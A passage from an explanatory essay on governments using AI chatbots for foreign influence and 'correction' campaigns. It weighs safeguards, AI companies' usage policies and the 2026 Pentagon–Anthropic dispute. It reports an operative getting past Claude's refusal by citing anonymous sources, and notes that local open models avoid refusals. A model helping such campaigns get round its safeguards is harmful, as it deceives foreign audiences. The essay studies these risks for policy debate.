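Others think the United States has no choice. William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that groups tied to the Chinese state "have explicitly designed AI at-scale systems for public opinion warfare" and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Garcia and Giordano (2026) argue in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, published on a National Defense University website, that a false story can affect events before officials have checked it, and that AI reduces the time between inventing a story and spreading it to almost nothing.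 An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) also argues that rivals are moving faster than American doctrine.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". OpenAI's principles partly support her point, since the company declines to base its limits on that distinction because people can describe the same operation as either offensive or defensive.

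The two positions are easier to reconcile if a government responds to a rival by finding and exposing the rival's accounts instead of arguing with its audience. A detector can help its owner evade detection, so Khlaaf's warning still applies, but less strongly than to a persuasion system.

Garcia and Giordano's own recommendations are mostly of this kind. They call for a centre to analyse and attribute campaigns, training to help personnel and allies resist manipulation, detection built into military planning, and more research. Their argument about time also counts against mass correction, because if a rumour does its damage before anyone can check it, corrections will come too late, however many are sent.

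The audience matters too. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers came to believe a raid was coming on Wednesday by helicopter instead of Tuesday by boat. Using AI to argue with whole populations in peacetime is much harder to justify.

Some doubt that these systems work well enough to be worth matching. Brooking said Russia's automated programme "is not very good", that past American efforts had also done poorly, and that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". Anthropic's report mostly supports him. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Across the report's nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through established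 state media. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian operative used Claude to prepare content for a radio station that broadcast it daily.

These cases probably understate what such operations can achieve, because Anthropic shut several of them down before they could find an audience. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* also argues against judging Chinese operations by likes and retweets. It describes a system of "cyber special operations" that combines online manipulation with offline coercion to target dissidents, as well as critics and officials abroad. Likes and retweets would not show whether a campaign had frightened a dissident into silence, which it can do without persuading anyone.

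The record of past campaigns should discourage governments from copying them in a correction programme. Correcting errors does not involve coercing critics, and a hidden campaign can do damage even if nobody reads it. The American accounts exposed in 2022 had almost no audience, but they embarrassed the Pentagon and led to a review.

### What each safeguard can do

No single safeguard covers all of these risks.

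| Safeguard | Helps most with | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truth constraint | False claims, drift towards persuasion | Misleading selections of true facts |
| Sponsor named in the message | Exposure, foreigners' lack of a say | False claims |
| Outside audit | The sponsor's own errors, one-sided correction | Whatever the auditor cannot see |
| Stored transcripts | Errors in fast, private conversations | The privacy of the people in them |
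| Human approval | Agents that act too fast | Errors that the reviewers share |
| Reports to the legislature | Messages reaching home audiences | Foreigners' lack of a vote |
| AI companies' rules | Fake people, hidden sponsors | Governments with their own models or special terms |

A truth constraint depends on the evidence the model receives. If A gives the model the full laboratory reports, it can detect that one batch failed. If A gives it only the mistaken briefing, it will repeat the error without breaking the constraint. Under a stricter design, officials would approve a file of claims with their sources, and the model would pass any question outside the file to a person. This would limit the conversation but make human approval practical, since staff would check perhaps 50 claims instead of eight million replies.

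Naming the sponsor would make a chatbot less persuasive. The British experiment suggests that a chatbot may lose about half of its effect when people learn its purpose and instructions. A government should accept that loss, because it is reasonable for people to be less persuaded once they know who is talking to them. In a crisis, other governments could also rely on a signed and verifiable channel, though it could not stop others from making fakes.

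An audit has to cover the false beliefs that a programme leaves alone as well as the ones it corrects. Suppose an independent pollster finds ten common false beliefs about country A among people in country B, six that hurt A's reputation and four that flatter it. If A has corrected five of the six and none of the four, an auditor can report that imbalance even if everything A said was true. Publishing the result would also help against rivals that call their own campaigns "correction", because they could copy the word much more easily than they could publish an unfavourable audit of themselves.

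DiResta's study of the Pentagon-linked news sites shows what an outsider can learn without the sponsor's cooperation. She recovered old articles from a public web archive and used Google's and Meta's public records to find advertisers and the countries that some advertisements targeted. But she could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines she catalogued. She would have found less if the programme had worked through private conversations, which leave nothing in a public archive.

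An auditor of a chatbot programme therefore needs transcripts. OpenAI's principles suggest audit logs for high-risk work with governments. But if a log of what Iranians told an American chatbot about their rulers leaked, they could go to prison. The sponsor could keep its model's replies in full and quickly delete users' messages and identifying details. An auditor could still check most claims for accuracy, but would find it harder to tell whether the model had exploited someone's fears.

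Reports to a legislature would be more useful if they covered actual conversations as well as plans. American defence committees could ask how many conversations a model held, how many errors reviewers found in a random sample and how many users were American. But legislators answer to their own voters, so they might be satisfied with a report that contained little about harm in B.

### What AI companies allow

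No rule in the four usage policies below names state influence campaigns as such, but all four restrict methods that such campaigns use.

| Company | Closest rules | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No deceit, impersonation or foreign election interference | Approval needed for national security work; case-by-case exceptions |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No hidden sponsors, fake personas or disguised networks of outlets | Tailored contracts with some governments |
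| Google, December 2024 | No deceptive claims about governmental or democratic processes, or passing AI text off as purely human | Exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh harm |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No fake accounts, fabricated endorsements or misleading people about AI use | None stated |

The rules come from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the acceptable use policy (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November.

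All four companies' policies would appear to rule out the invented nurse who vouched for A's factory. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI would accept a signed chatbot that gives accurate answers about flour, but OpenAI might have to approve it first, because its approval rule covers "national security" purposes and the government justifies correcting foreign beliefs as a security measure. Only Anthropic expressly bars customers from planting disguised sources for search engines and AI systems to repeat. None of the four expressly requires a programme to correct errors that favour its sponsor.

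The rules block some requests. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, but the operative then attributed the story to anonymous sources. A government that runs an open model on its own computers does not face these refusals.

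The exceptions are harder to judge. In December 2025, Anthropic's support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* said that selected agencies could, for example, analyze foreign intelligence, but that the ban on disinformation campaigns remained. Anthropic considers, among other things, how much independent and democratic oversight an agency has. The current policy's clause on government contracts does not repeat the promise about disinformation. OpenAI's principles rule out some uses for every government, such as mass domestic surveillance and evading legal oversight, but they do not mention persuading foreigners.

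In 2026 the Pentagon challenged the idea that companies should set such limits. In a memo of 9 January it insisted on using commercial AI for any purpose that complied with American law, regardless of the makers' usage policies, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon and Anthropic clash over AI weapons and surveillance safeguards*. On 21 February Fortune (2026) reported that only xAI had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Google and OpenAI soon accepted similar terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Anthropic refused, and on 4 March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using its products, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic called the designation punishment.

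*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) cites a company spokesperson as saying that the disputed limits concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The outcome also affects persuasion, because American law lets the military hide its role in influence operations under certain conditions. If a model is supplied for "any lawful purpose", and that phrase means what it appears to mean, the military could use it to write for a hidden campaign that the maker's public policy forbids.

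Outsiders cannot check whether the contracts close this gap. After criticism of its agreement, OpenAI negotiated additional terms that it described as preventing domestic spying. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company had published only snippets of the text.
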